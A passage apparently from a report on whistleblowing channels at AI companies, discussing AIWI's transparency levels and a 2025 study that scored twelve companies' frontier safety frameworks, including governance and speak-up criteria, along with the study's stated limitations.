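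AIWI says it grades transparency, not quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation, while one with an excellent system that it kept private would stay at Level 0. Still, Level 2 requires much of the information needed to judge whether a channel works, and a lab that tracked the six measures would already have most of it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for the risk governance criteria, which include risk culture and speaking up, was 20%. A company that matched the best performer on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, which shows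 that much stronger written commitments are possible.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their written commitments say, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Safety frameworks also mainly cover catastrophic risks from models, so a company that keeps its rules for reporting a colleague in a staff handbook could get little credit for them. A company could also get credit for promising a speak-up culture in its framework even if its hotline number doesn't work. Raters could learn more about actual use by asking each company for the results of its latest test report and its silence rate.
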